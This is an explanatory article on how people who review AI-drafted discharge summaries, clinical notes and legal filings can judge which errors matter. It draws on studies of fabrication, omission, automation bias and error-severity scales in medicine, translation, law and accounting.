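# Judging which errors matter when reviewing AI output

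## What is a reviewer of AI output being asked to judge?

Many organisations now have an AI system write the first version of a document and a person review it. The reviewer is responsible for checking the AI output before anyone relies on it, and has the authority to correct or reject it. A lawyer reading an AI-drafted contract before it goes to the client is a reviewer, and so is a doctor signing an AI-drafted clinic note. Victoria University of Wellington's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (2026) describes the same role in business, where organisations want a "human in the loop" for legal and reputational reasons.

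The most detailed accounts come from medicine. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps for a clinic note. A microphone picks up the consultation, speech recognition transcribes it, and a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, drafts a note from the transcript. The clinician reviews and approves the draft, which then goes into the patient's record. In one comparison of products, the first draft for a 15-minute appointment took about a minute to appear. In simulations, clinicians needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit each draft.

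Routine practice may be quicker. Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, report a median editing time of 93 seconds at a large health care provider in Sweden. They measured from the first edit to the last, which leaves out any reading done before the first edit. They also excluded 138,196 notes with no recorded edits, which clinicians may have used as drafted, changed later in another system or thrown away. Some of the researchers work for the company that sells the tool.

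Checking an AI draft takes up much of the time that the draft saves. A discharge summary describes a hospital stay for the patient's other doctors, and one Stanford physician estimates that writing one takes 15 to 30 minutes. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports on a ten-week pilot in which 11 physicians received AI drafts of these summaries every morning. The physicians believed they were saving more than ten minutes per summary, but according to the time logs they saved three at most.

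### Error, severity and whether to look

People tend to mix up three questions when they talk about checking AI output: whether there is an error, how severe it is, and whether it is worth looking for.

The reviewer checks for errors by comparing the draft with its source or with the facts. An error's severity is how much harm it would do in a given use if nobody corrected it. A wrong date that is only a nuisance in a club newsletter can lose a case if it appears in a court filing. Whether an error is worth looking for depends on its severity, how often errors of that kind occur, how long the check takes, and how likely the check is to find it. The reviewer has to make some judgment about this before finding any errors, because it determines where to look.

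The Stanford pilot shows how far the answers can differ. Physicians gave feedback on 100 drafts and noted omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and unsupported content in 2, but they rated 88 of the drafts, unedited, as having no potential for harm. Most of the feedback concerned drafts that the physicians had chosen to use, so it may leave out the worst ones. Much of the missing material was of the kind that TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes from the published paper, such as largely unchanged plans for stable chronic conditions.

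One draft was rated as likely to cause moderate harm. It recorded a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but did not mention that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment, or that the oral antibiotics were meant to prevent an unrelated condition. Two independent investigators then examined the case and decided that the draft posed no risk. People can agree that a sentence is missing and still disagree about what harm the omission could cause, which is one reason researchers have built severity scales.

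Error counts are a poor guide to danger for the same reason. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians scored AI-written and physician-written summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing which was which. The AI summaries averaged 2.91 errors each, about 60% more than the 1.82 in the physicians' summaries. But on a harm scale from 0 to 7, where 4 or more meant a potential for permanent harm, six of the AI's errors and five of the physicians' scored at least 4. When the reviewers judged each summary as a whole, the AI summaries scored somewhat worse for harm, though their average was still below 1.

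That analysis dates from July 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. UA.News' *In 95% of cases, doctors chose AI-generated discharge summaries* is a secondhand report of a newer comparison from Stony Brook University, in which reviewers preferred the AI summary for 95% of 60 hospital stays. The reviewers still found errors in both kinds of summary, and the researchers want a physician to check every draft.

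In the 2024 figures, the 100 AI summaries contained roughly 290 errors, and about one in fifty of those errors had the potential for permanent harm. A reviewer who gave every error equal attention would have spent nearly all of it on errors without that potential.

A consequential error is one that would change a decision, an action or someone's outcome if nobody corrected it. Studies give such errors labels like "major", "significant" or "critical". *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) calls an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. O'Kane and colleagues describe a case from orthodontics in which a speech recognition system turned an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day into one to wear it for at least ten minutes. A minor error is one that would change nothing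 important, such as a wrong job title in meeting minutes.

### An invented discharge summary

In this invented case, a patient is about to leave hospital. An AI system has drafted the discharge summary from the patient's record, and a physician has to check and sign it. The draft reads well and is accurate apart from six flaws.

| Item | In the patient's record | In the AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the clinic | Spelt correctly | Misspelt |
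| Old ankle sprain, now healed | Correct date | Wrong date |
| Anticoagulant (a drug that prevents blood clots) | Twice daily | Once daily |
| Penicillin allergy | Present | Missing |
| Chest pain | "No chest pain" | "Chest pain" |
| Follow-up scan | In six weeks | In six months |

The details are made up, but the kinds of flaw are real. In the study protocol *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, physicians log errors in AI-written discharge documents, in categories that include wrong dosages, wrong allergy information, wrong follow-up plans and missing instructions.

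Two terms describe most of the errors in such a draft. A fabrication, which many studies call a hallucination, is content that the source does not support. The six-month scan is one, since nothing in the record supports it. Some fabrications are invented outright. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that a book about AI and truth contained several invented or misattributed quotations. But losing a single word can also create a fabrication. Asgari and colleagues count reversed negatives, like the dropped "no" before "chest pain", as a type of hallucination, and these accounted for 56 of the 191 hallucinations that the study found.

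An omission is something the output should contain but doesn't, like the penicillin allergy. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a physician noticed that an AI summary had left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, although one of the source notes mentioned it.

Identifying an error is harder to separate from judging its severity when the error is an omission. Every summary leaves things out on purpose, so a reviewer has to make some of the judgement about importance before calling a gap an error. The definition in *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* counts missing information only if it was necessary for safe and effective care. The doctors who labelled notes for Asgari and colleagues likewise marked a sentence from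 the consultation as omitted only if it was clinically relevant.

It also matters which errors one counts. Asgari and colleagues had doctors compare 450 AI-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. The doctors found 1,712 omitted sentences and 191 hallucinated ones, a ratio of about nine to one. Among major errors, the ratio was about 3.4 to one (286 to 84). The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the rates themselves are of historical interest, and the authors work for a company with a product of this kind. The difference between the ratios is more useful, because it shows that hallucinations were much more likely than omissions to be major. A reviewer who went by frequency alone would look for omissions and give too little time to hallucinations.

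### How a review goes wrong

The obvious failure is a miss, an error that the reviewer doesn't notice. For example, the physician might sign the invented summary without seeing that it omits the allergy. A review can also fail by using up time on things that would have hurt nobody. Sometimes the reviewer raises a false alarm by flagging a correct or harmless passage as a serious error. The physician might delay the discharge to query a blood pressure tablet, and the pharmacy might then confirm that the draft was right. Sometimes the reviewer raises no alarm but spends ten minutes tidying headings. The two failures are connected because time spent on harmless details leaves less time to check the doses.

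Detectability is how likely a check is to find an error that is there. Comparing the medicine list with the record line by line will probably expose the wrong anticoagulant dose, but rereading the draft on its own probably won't, because "once daily" looks ordinary in a list of medicines. Detectability is separate from severity, and safety engineers have long treated it that way. Hospital teams use a worksheet in the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *QI Essentials Toolkit* to work out how a process might fail, and it has separate columns for severity, likelihood of occurrence and likelihood of detection.

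Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, can also affect the reviewer's judgment. For example, a physician might remember telling the patient to take the anticoagulant morning and evening, read "once daily" in the draft, and assume that the draft must be right. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the idea to research on aviation. The EU's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, now requires suppliers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee those systems to remain aware of this tendency.

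To measure how many errors reviewers miss, researchers need to know in advance which errors are there. They therefore plant known errors, called seeded errors, in the material, either to train reviewers or to see what they catch. A trainer might change one dose in a practice summary and count how many trainees notice. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study of this kind by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

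Three more terms describe how the work is organised. The review budget is the share of outputs that reviewers can check, or the amount of time they have for checking. If staff on a ward have one free hour to sign twenty summaries, their budget is three minutes per summary. Triage means ranking outputs so that reviewers see the riskiest first or read them most closely. For example, a hospital might send every summary that contains a new anticoagulant to a pharmacist before the rest. Quality estimation, a term from translation, means scoring a translation automatically without a correct version to compare it with. If a program scored one translated patient leaflet 60 out of 100 and another 95, a human translator would check the lower-scoring leaflet first.

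### Discernment

In *The AI Fluency Framework*, Dakan and Feller (2025) call the general ability to judge AI output "discernment" and define it as "accurately assessing the usefulness of AI outputs and behaviours". It is one of four competencies, along with delegation (deciding whether and how to use AI for a task), description (telling the system what one wants) and diligence (taking responsibility for the result). Rick Dakan of Ringling College of Art and Design and Joseph Feller of University College Cork developed courses from the framework with the AI company Anthropic.

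Dakan and Feller further divide discernment into three kinds. Product discernment is judging the quality of the output, process discernment is judging whether the collaboration between person and AI is working, and performance discernment is judging whether an AI acting on its own serves its users well. The course lesson in Anthropic's *AI Fluency* defines process discernment a little differently, as judging how the AI arrived at its output, including gaps in its reasoning. Someone reviewing a finished draft in a few minutes is doing nearly all product discernment. The framework puts fact-checking and vouching for the result under diligence, so a physician who signs a discharge summary needs both discernment and diligence.

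Judging severity is a narrower skill than discernment. "Usefulness" is a judgment of the whole output, including its relevance, tone and length as well as its accuracy. A draft can be good overall and still contain one line that would injure a patient. The definition includes no guidance on weighing that line against a page of sound text, and probably wasn't meant to, since the framework covers everything from emails to game characters.

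The Anthropic lesson does suggest what the narrower skill requires. In its main exercise, learners ask for three AI explanations of a subject they know well, look for mistakes, and then consider how someone without their expertise would have managed. The same question applies to the invented summary. A careful clerk could find all six flaws by checking it against the patient's record. But to say how each flaw would affect the patient, the clerk would need to know some medicine, who will read the summary next, and what that reader will do based on it.

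## Why can a trivial error and a serious one look the same?

The wording of the invented discharge summary gives little help in ranking its six flaws. It might even mislead, since the misspelt clinic name is easier to notice than the wrong anticoagulant dose. This is partly because of written language itself, which would affect a human typist's work too, and partly because of how developers train language models and how people use the text afterwards.

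### Small changes of form

An error of one character or one word can greatly change what a text means. An extra zero turns 5 mg into 50 mg, and a missing "not" reverses an instruction. If a referral says "left kidney" instead of "right kidney", a surgeon could operate on the healthy one. If an AI system writes `age > 18` instead of `age >= 18` in a program meant to admit people aged 18 or over, the program still runs without an error message, but it turns away everyone who is 18.

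Edit distance is a common measure of how much two texts differ. It counts the characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. The distance from "5 mg" to "50 mg" is one, the same as from "clinic" to "clinc". The distance from "hypertension" to "high blood pressure" is more than ten, although the two mean the same thing. Programs that score a text by its similarity to a correct version can have the same problem.

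Asgari and colleagues ran 18 rounds of tests on clinical notes, with 25 consultations in each round, and recruited 50 doctors to check the notes. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The doctors found fabrications in 1.47% of the 12,999 sentences and rated 44% of those fabrications as major. Someone who knew only that a sentence was fabricated could have guessed whether the error was major with little better than chance accuracy.

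Fabrications of the same type also differed in severity. The doctors counted 82 outright inventions, 56 reversed negatives, 33 passages that mixed up separate topics and 20 invented causes. Two of the outright inventions were follow-up plans with no basis in the transcript. One was for the patient to rest and keep taking Advil, a brand of ibuprofen, and the doctors rated it minor. The other was "Urgent referral to emergency department for further evaluation and management", and they rated it major.

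In that case, the word "urgent" is at least a hint to the reader. Two of the invented causes are harder to tell apart. One note described a patient's chest pain as "possibly stress related", and another described a chronic cough as "possibly exacerbated by smoking". The doctors rated the first error major and the second minor. Both are worded equally cautiously, but a reader who accepts stress as the cause of chest pain may stop looking for heart disease.

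GPT-4 wrote nearly all of these notes, but clinicians wrote the ones scored in one of the 18 rounds, so the totals may include 25 notes by clinicians. Those notes contained slightly more major fabrications than the AI notes from one of the best rounds, but fewer omissions.

### What the training loss penalises

Developers begin by training a language model to predict text. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then compares those probabilities with the token that really did come next and computes a penalty, called the loss:

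loss = −Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

The loss is a sum over every token in the text. A token adds almost nothing if the model gave it a probability near 1, and a lot if that probability was near 0. Training adjusts the model to lower the total.

The loss formula has no term for harm. Suppose that one training note contains the words "a slight cough" and another contains "5 mg". In the first, the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "slight" and 0.3 to "mild". In the second, it assigns 0.7 to "5" and 0.3 to "50". The loss at either token is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. Training lowers the score of each wrong token in proportion to the probability the model gave it, so it lowers the scores of "mild" and "50" by the same amount, even though "mild" is a near-synonym of "slight" and "50" would be a tenfold overdose.

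A dose is also a small part of a document. In a 400-token note, raising the probability of the correct dose from 0.7 to 0.99 would lower the average loss per token by less than 0.001, so a developer who watched only the average would barely notice the improvement.

Models trained this way can still get doses right, because correct doses are far more common in medical text than wrong ones, and when a transcript contains the dose, copying it is usually the best prediction. But the loss gives no more weight to getting a dose right than to matching an adjective.

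Later training can change this, because developers also train models on answers that people or programs have scored, and those scores can reflect how serious an error is. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal benchmark in which an invented citation, or any other factual mistake that matters to the case, reduces the whole submission's score on the main measure to zero. The benchmark is for testing models, but a developer could use the same rule to reward a model during training.

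Such a reward can reflect only the errors that the grader notices. If a grader reads "once daily" and sees nothing wrong, the draft earns full marks and training reinforces whatever produced it. A single score for a whole document also gives little information about which of its several hundred tokens caused the problem. Training cannot recover a dose that the microphone failed to pick up, but it can make the model more likely to leave a gap for the doctor to fill.

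In a comparison by Asgari and colleagues, a prompt that specified which details mattered did better than one that stressed the stakes. The earlier prompt described every decision as "life or death". The later one dropped that line and gave much more specific instructions, such as to list each medicine with its dose and frequency, to state whether the patient had any drug allergies, and to include every important negative finding. Major fabrications fell from 4 to 1 in 25 notes, and major omissions fell from 24 to 10. However, the counts are small, and several parts of the prompt changed at once.

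### One tone for true and false statements

Clinical notes, contracts and reference books consist mostly of flat statements, and a model trained on them writes the same way. A doctor who couldn't remember a dose might write "check with pharmacy". A model can also flag a gap, but how often this happens varies greatly between models.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions on a broad range of topics. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the firm measures the share it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November 2026 rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

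The 59% rate is the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed on 11% of the others, so out of 100 questions it got about 58 right and 5 wrong and declined 37. A model with the same knowledge that guessed at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% would get about 25 wrong. Its user would see 83 answers, and about three in ten would be false.

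More knowledgeable models don't necessarily guess less. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy on the questions was ten percentage points higher than Gemini 4 Argon's, but Carbon also had the higher guess rate. It matters to a reviewer which model wrote the draft, because one model would fill a gap with a plausible answer where another would leave it open.

These rates come from a test of recall, and they don't predict how often a model will misstate a dose from a record it has been given. They also count all wrong answers equally, so they don't measure how serious the errors are.

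### The same sentence in different uses

An error's severity depends on who relies on the text and what for, and the sentence containing the error usually doesn't show either. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of an answer that cites a rule of US federal appeals procedure for a 30-day deadline. The rule is real and on topic, but the answer states it too broadly. The deadline is 30 days in most civil cases between private parties, so a client in one of those could rely on the answer and lose nothing. A defendant convicted in a federal criminal case generally has only 14 days to appeal, and could lose the chance to appeal by relying on the same sentence.

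The doctors who checked the clinical notes made a similar distinction between two notes that left out what the patient had said about smoking. They rated the omission minor for a patient with asthma who didn't smoke, but major for a patient with chest pain who smoked two packs a day, because smoking is a risk factor for heart attacks.

The way a text is used can also change after someone has reviewed it. The misspelt clinic name in the discharge summary is harmless as long as a person reads it. If the hospital later installs software that sends referrals to whichever clinic the summary names, the same misspelling could stop a referral from arriving. Neither the model nor the original reviewer could have predicted that from the draft.

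### Omissions and early slips

A reviewer can see a wrong dose on the page and question it, but a note with an omission usually still reads smoothly. Asgari and colleagues had their doctors check the transcripts as well as the notes. The doctors marked 3.45% of the 49,590 transcript sentences as wrongly left out, and they rated 16.7% of these omissions as major. More than half of the major omissions concerned the problem that had brought the patient in, and about a third concerned the patient's background, including past illnesses, medicines and allergies.

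One note left out the doctor's instruction to a patient to call back straight away if a pregnancy test was positive. Another left out a patient's report that their heart had been racing since the morning, which the labelling doctor thought pointed towards a blood clot in the lung or an infection. Someone reading only the finished notes would have had no reason to suspect that either detail was missing.

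The same problem arises in law. TechRadar's *AI's most dangerous answers are the ones that are 95% right*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the compliance company Enhesa, describes a hypothetical business that asks which statute governs chemical discharges. The AI names a decades-old water act without mentioning its later amendments. The answer is true but incomplete, and the business may learn about the amendments only when it receives a fine. Enhesa has an interest in this argument, but the example is realistic.

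A newer model can be more likely to leave out key facts than the one it replaces. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on one test in the company's coding index for this reason.

A fixed layout can make some omissions visible. In several of the rounds that Asgari and colleagues ran, the model had to fill in set fields and write "not mentioned" for anything missing from the transcript. A doctor who remembers discussing allergies can then see that "not mentioned" is wrong in that field. As the researchers improved the instructions for this format, major omissions fell from 61 to none in 25 notes. The layout was there from the start, so the later instructions probably caused most of the drop.

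Errors can also spread. A language model chooses each token based on all the text before it, including its own mistakes. If a draft wrongly says near the top that a patient had chest pain, the model may go on to list heart disease as a possible diagnosis and suggest a heart scan. The finished draft would then be internally consistent, and more convincing than if the error had stayed in one line. When one AI system passes its output to another, the second treats the first one's error as fact.

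Asgari and colleagues also tested a two-step method, in which the model first extracted a list of short facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. Compared with an earlier round in which it wrote directly from the transcript, major fabrications rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. Errors and omissions in the first step probably carried over into the second, but this is a guess, because the published results don't trace individual errors between steps.

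### Three legal errors in one format

A standard format can hide errors, as it does in legal citations. In American legal writing, "500 U.S. at 105" means page 105 of volume 500 of the *United States Reports*, which publishes Supreme Court decisions. The citation looks equally official whether or not the case exists, supports the lawyer's argument, or contains the relevant passage on that page.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. They sorted the errors they saw in court filings into five types, then planted errors of each type in excerpts from real briefs. The table shows one example of each type.

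| Type of error | Original | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Case that doesn't exist | 133 S. Ct. 1017 | 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183 |
| Wrong case name | Cinel v. Connick, 15 F.3d 1338 | Boone v. Vinson, 15 F.3d 1338 |
| Wrong page | 830 F.3d at 514 | 830 F.3d at 511 |
| Misquotation | "falls within those carve-outs" | "resides within those exclusions" |
| Misdescribed ruling | These rules cannot support a claim for retaliatory discharge | Any private policies cannot support a claim for retaliatory discharge under Kansas law |

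An invented case leaves an argument without support and can lead to penalties for the lawyer. In *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers who had filed a brief with citations that ChatGPT had made up. The misdescribed ruling in the table is also serious, because it turns a statement about particular rules into one about all private policies. The misquotation means the same as the original, although a court may still object to it. The wrong page number is the hardest error to rate, because the passage may be three pages further on, which wastes a minute of the judge's time, or the case may not support the argument on any page, which is much more serious.

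Looking up the case in a database exposes the first two types but not the others. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reproduces an example from a real filing. The filing correctly cites *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a real case, but quotes a sentence that does not appear in the opinion.

Verma also tested whether AI models could detect altered citations when given the cited text. The models flagged at least 93% of the errors when the alteration replaced the case with an unrelated one, but between 37% and 61% of the errors in court opinions when it changed only the page number. They tended to accept a page because it was about the right subject, even when it didn't support the claim. The models were not the newest, but human readers in a hurry could easily make the same mistake.

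Software built for lawyers has not removed the problem. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools, some advertised as free of hallucinations, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, compared with at least 58% for general-purpose models. Those figures predate the current tools, but in October 2026 a federal court was still reviewing filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. One public count of court cases with AI hallucinations has reached 2,203, including 1,264 from 2026.

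Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models. About 25% of the citations from the earliest models were hallucinations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the newest model they tested. They counted a citation as a hallucination only if the case didn't exist or had the wrong name, so a real case with a misdescribed ruling would have passed as correct.

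An unfamiliar case name is also weaker evidence of an error than it used to be. The earliest models mostly cited landmark cases that a lawyer might know from memory, but some later models cited much less familiar ones.

### When the output does carry a warning

Some serious errors are easy to see. Most pharmacists would question a prescription for 5,000 mg of a drug normally taken in 5 mg doses. The citations that Liu and colleagues invented for their test had implausible volume numbers, page numbers and abbreviations, which an experienced lawyer might notice. Citations invented by a real model may be more plausible.

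Contradictions are another clue. If a summary has "once daily" in the medicine list and "morning and evening" in the advice to the patient, a reviewer can tell that one of them is wrong without opening the record. When Liu and colleagues planted invented cases and wrong case names in briefs, they changed every mention of the citation so that a checker couldn't find the error by comparing mentions. A model that repeats its own early error removes the clue in the same way.

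A poor-quality source is also a warning sign, since a model is more likely to make mistakes with a noisy recording or a muddled patient record than with a clear one. These signs suggest that something may be wrong, but they don't show how much it matters. For example, a contradiction about the date of an old ankle sprain is as easy to see as one about an anticoagulant.

An error's position can be a better guide to its severity than its appearance. Asgari and colleagues found major fabrications in every section of the notes, but most often in the plan, which tells colleagues and patients what to do next. They give the plan's share as 21%, apparently of all 191 fabrications, which would mean that the plan contained about 40 of the 84 major ones. A false sentence there can look just like one in the patient's history, but someone is much more likely to act on it.

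## How is the severity of an error graded, and do graders agree?

It is hard to tell from an error's wording how much harm it could do, so people who need to compare errors use written scales. Translators, radiologists, pharmacists and accountants have developed theirs separately, for different purposes. Some scales are based on how much the meaning has changed, others on which decision might go wrong, and others on what harm has already happened.

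### Points for changes in meaning

In translation research, the usual scale is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which came out of two EU research projects. An annotator highlights each error, labels it with a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and gives it a severity. Each severity carries penalty points, so a lower total is better. The standard points come from Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*:

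| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Passage too garbled for anyone to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Matter of taste | 0 |

A major error is one that may confuse or mislead the reader, either because it significantly changes the meaning or because it is in a visible or important part of the text. A minor error is one that readers would notice but that wouldn't mislead them. Punctuation errors usually count for almost nothing, but leaving the comma out of "Let's eat, grandma" is a major error.

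Suppose two systems translate a ten-sentence leaflet for patients. The first makes one error, changing "take one tablet" to "take two tablets", which is a major error and adds 5 penalty points. The second gets the dose right but has an awkward phrase in six of its sentences, and these minor errors add 1 point each, for a total of 6. The first translation therefore scores better, even though it doubles the dose. This can happen only if the minor errors come from more than one segment (a sentence or a few sentences), because annotators mark at most five errors per segment, and five minor errors only tie with a major one.

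The original MQM guidelines would reverse the result. They recommend 1 point for a minor error, 10 for a major one and 100 for a "critical" one, so the wrong dose would count for at least 10 points.

Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best combined a stable ranking of translation systems with clear differences between them, not because it estimated harm. They also dropped the critical grade, because what counts as critical depends on how the translation will be used, and they expected annotators to disagree about it. That makes sense for comparing general-purpose systems over more than a thousand segments, but someone reviewing the leaflet knows what it is for and needs the critical grade most.

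### Decisions and harm

Medical scales are designed for a more specific use. For the *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset* (Yu, Endo and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists compared 200 chest X-ray reports with the correct reports for the same X-rays. The researchers chose the 200 from an existing collection for their similarity to the correct reports, so the dataset covers errors in reports that were nearly right.

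The radiologists counted errors in six categories: a false finding, a missing finding, a finding in the wrong place, a finding with the wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that the correct report doesn't make, and a missing comparison. Within each category, they counted clinically significant and insignificant errors separately. Errors in the same category can differ in significance. For example, a tumour reported in the wrong lung and an old scar reported slightly too high are both findings in the wrong place.

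Other medical researchers have replaced the two-way split with four levels based on the response needed. Radiologists who corrected reports for the *ReFiSco* dataset rated each error as not actionable, actionable but not urgent, urgent, or emergent, according to *FineRadScore* (2024). For another dataset, *MedVAL-Bench* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2026), 12 physicians graded 840 AI-written medical texts. At level 1 no expert needs to review the text, at level 2 review is optional, at level 3 it is required, and at level 4 an expert has to rewrite the text.

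Medication safety teams often grade harm that has already happened. Many hospitals use an index from the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), which has nine categories, from A to I. Category A covers circumstances that could lead to an error, and B covers errors that didn't reach the patient. In C and D the error reached the patient without causing harm, but in D someone had to monitor the patient or intervene to make sure the patient wasn't harmed. E to H range from temporary harm to harm that required life-saving treatment, and I covers errors that may have contributed to a death.

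Accountants call a misstatement "material" if it matters to the people who rely on the accounts. A common rule of thumb treated anything below 5% of a figure such as net income as immaterial. In 1999 the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial reporting by listed companies, warned against relying on that rule alone. Under their Staff Accounting Bulletin 99, a misstatement is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable person relying on the accounts would consider it important. Accountants can start with a percentage, but they must also look at the circumstances.

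Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $100 million, and it earns $99 million but reports $101 million. The overstatement is only about 2%, but it hides that the company missed the forecast, and some investors would have sold their shares if they had known. The bulletin lists other small misstatements that may be material, such as those that turn a loss into a profit, hide a breach of a loan agreement, raise managers' pay or conceal an unlawful transaction.

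Most of these scales grade an error by what someone would do differently because of it, such as an investor selling or a doctor ordering another scan. Even the NCC MERP index separates several of its categories by the response the patient needed, such as monitoring or a hospital stay. Asgari and colleagues similarly classify an error as major if it could change diagnosis or management. MQM is a partial exception, because the annotator only has to consider whether the reader would get the meaning wrong.

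*Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) graded errors in short AI-written hotel descriptions by their likely consequences for the business. An error's impact was high if clients would probably ask for compensation or the company's reputation was at serious risk, medium if clients might complain, and low if they probably wouldn't complain.

### Potential harm, worst cases and totals

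A tenfold overdose belongs in NCC MERP category B if a pharmacist catches it before it reaches the patient, and in category I if nobody catches it and the patient dies. These categories are useful to a hospital measuring how much harm its errors cause. They are little help to a reviewer, because every error the reviewer catches in an unsigned draft would be in category B.

To grade an error's severity, a reviewer has to predict how much harm it would cause if left uncorrected. Once the reviewer corrects the error, nobody can find out whether the prediction was right.

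The forecast also depends on whether the grader imagines the worst case or the usual one. In the worst case, a patient whose penicillin allergy is missing from the discharge summary receives penicillin and dies. More often, the patient doesn't need an antibiotic, or mentions the allergy, or the pharmacy has it on file. If graders always imagine the worst case, they will give so many errors top grades that the grades become useless for ranking, since even a misspelt clinic name could delay urgent treatment. But they will overlook the rare disasters that a review is supposed to prevent if they always imagine the usual case.

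Published scales can confuse how severe an error is with how likely it is to cause harm. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) defines level 3 of its four-level scale as errors that "could plausibly affect" interpretation or decisions. Its description of level 4 combines errors that "could result in" unsafe decisions with a "high likelihood" of compromising understanding or safety. A missing allergy fits "could result in" better than "high likelihood". Failure mode analysis avoids some of this confusion because teams score likelihood separately from severity.

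Another dispute is about adding errors up. The leaflet with the double dose won because its rival's minor errors together counted for more than a single major error. Simple counts have a similar weakness, which *RaTEScore* (2024) illustrates with two reports from the ReXVal dataset that have the same average total of 1.33 errors. One report put a breathing tube about 3.5 cm from the point where the windpipe divides, which would be safe, when the tube actually ended within 1 cm of it, which is too close. The other mentioned only that the monitoring and support devices had hardly changed, and left out an enlarged heart and the collapse of two lobes of the right lung.

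Error totals also tend to rise with report length. In the same dataset, reports of fewer than ten words commonly have no errors, while those of more than 25 words average over three. A report can therefore score well by including very little.

There is still a case for adding errors up, because enough awkward sentences can make a patient give up on a leaflet, and several small misstatements can together give a false picture of a company. Under Bulletin 99, accountants must consider misstatements both separately and together. But if one misstatement makes the accounts materially wrong, they remain so even if others offset it. A similar rule would suit AI output. Minor errors could add up to something serious, but good text elsewhere would not make up for an error that gives a dangerous dose.

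The dispute has mattered less for ranking translation systems than the leaflet example suggests. Freitag and colleagues got almost the same ranking from major errors alone as from the full score. But the dispute may matter more as translation quality improves. Minor errors accounted for 0.54 of the 0.75 points per segment in the best English–German translation they scored, which was by a human. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) likewise observe in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* that minor errors increasingly separate the top systems.

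### Do graders find the same errors?

Two graders can disagree about whether a passage contains an error, or about how severe the error is. A single agreement figure often combines both kinds of disagreement.

Raw percentages can also make agreement look better than it is. If two people each flagged 5 out of 100 reports at random, they would still agree on about 90, because most reports would get no flag from either. Researchers therefore use statistics such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which are 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

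In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, two senior radiologists judged whether reports contained an error. At one centre they agreed on about 98% of the reports, but kappa was lower, at 0.78, and when one of them found an error, the other agreed about 79% of the time. At a second centre, kappa was 0.85. In *RadCLARE*, two radiologists checked 1,000 reports for errors and reached a kappa of 0.77.

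Translators agree much less often. Almaghout and colleagues compared the errors that different professionals had marked in the same Chinese–English and English–German translations. When one annotator marked an error, another had marked an overlapping passage only about half the time, even though a single shared character counted as an overlap. Comparing the translators with the radiologists is a little unfair, since the radiologists at the two centres only had to agree that a report contained an error somewhere.

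Agreement was lower still for the hotel descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues hired 124 crowd workers and had two of them mark each description. The two workers' marks overlapped about three times in ten, and less often when the type of error also had to match. The workers were not experts, and only 24% passed the attention checks. The company's specialists examined a sample of the marked passages and found no error in slightly over half of them, so much of the disagreement was about false alarms. The researchers suspect that workers marked a fact as an error when they couldn't quickly find it in the hotel's full description.

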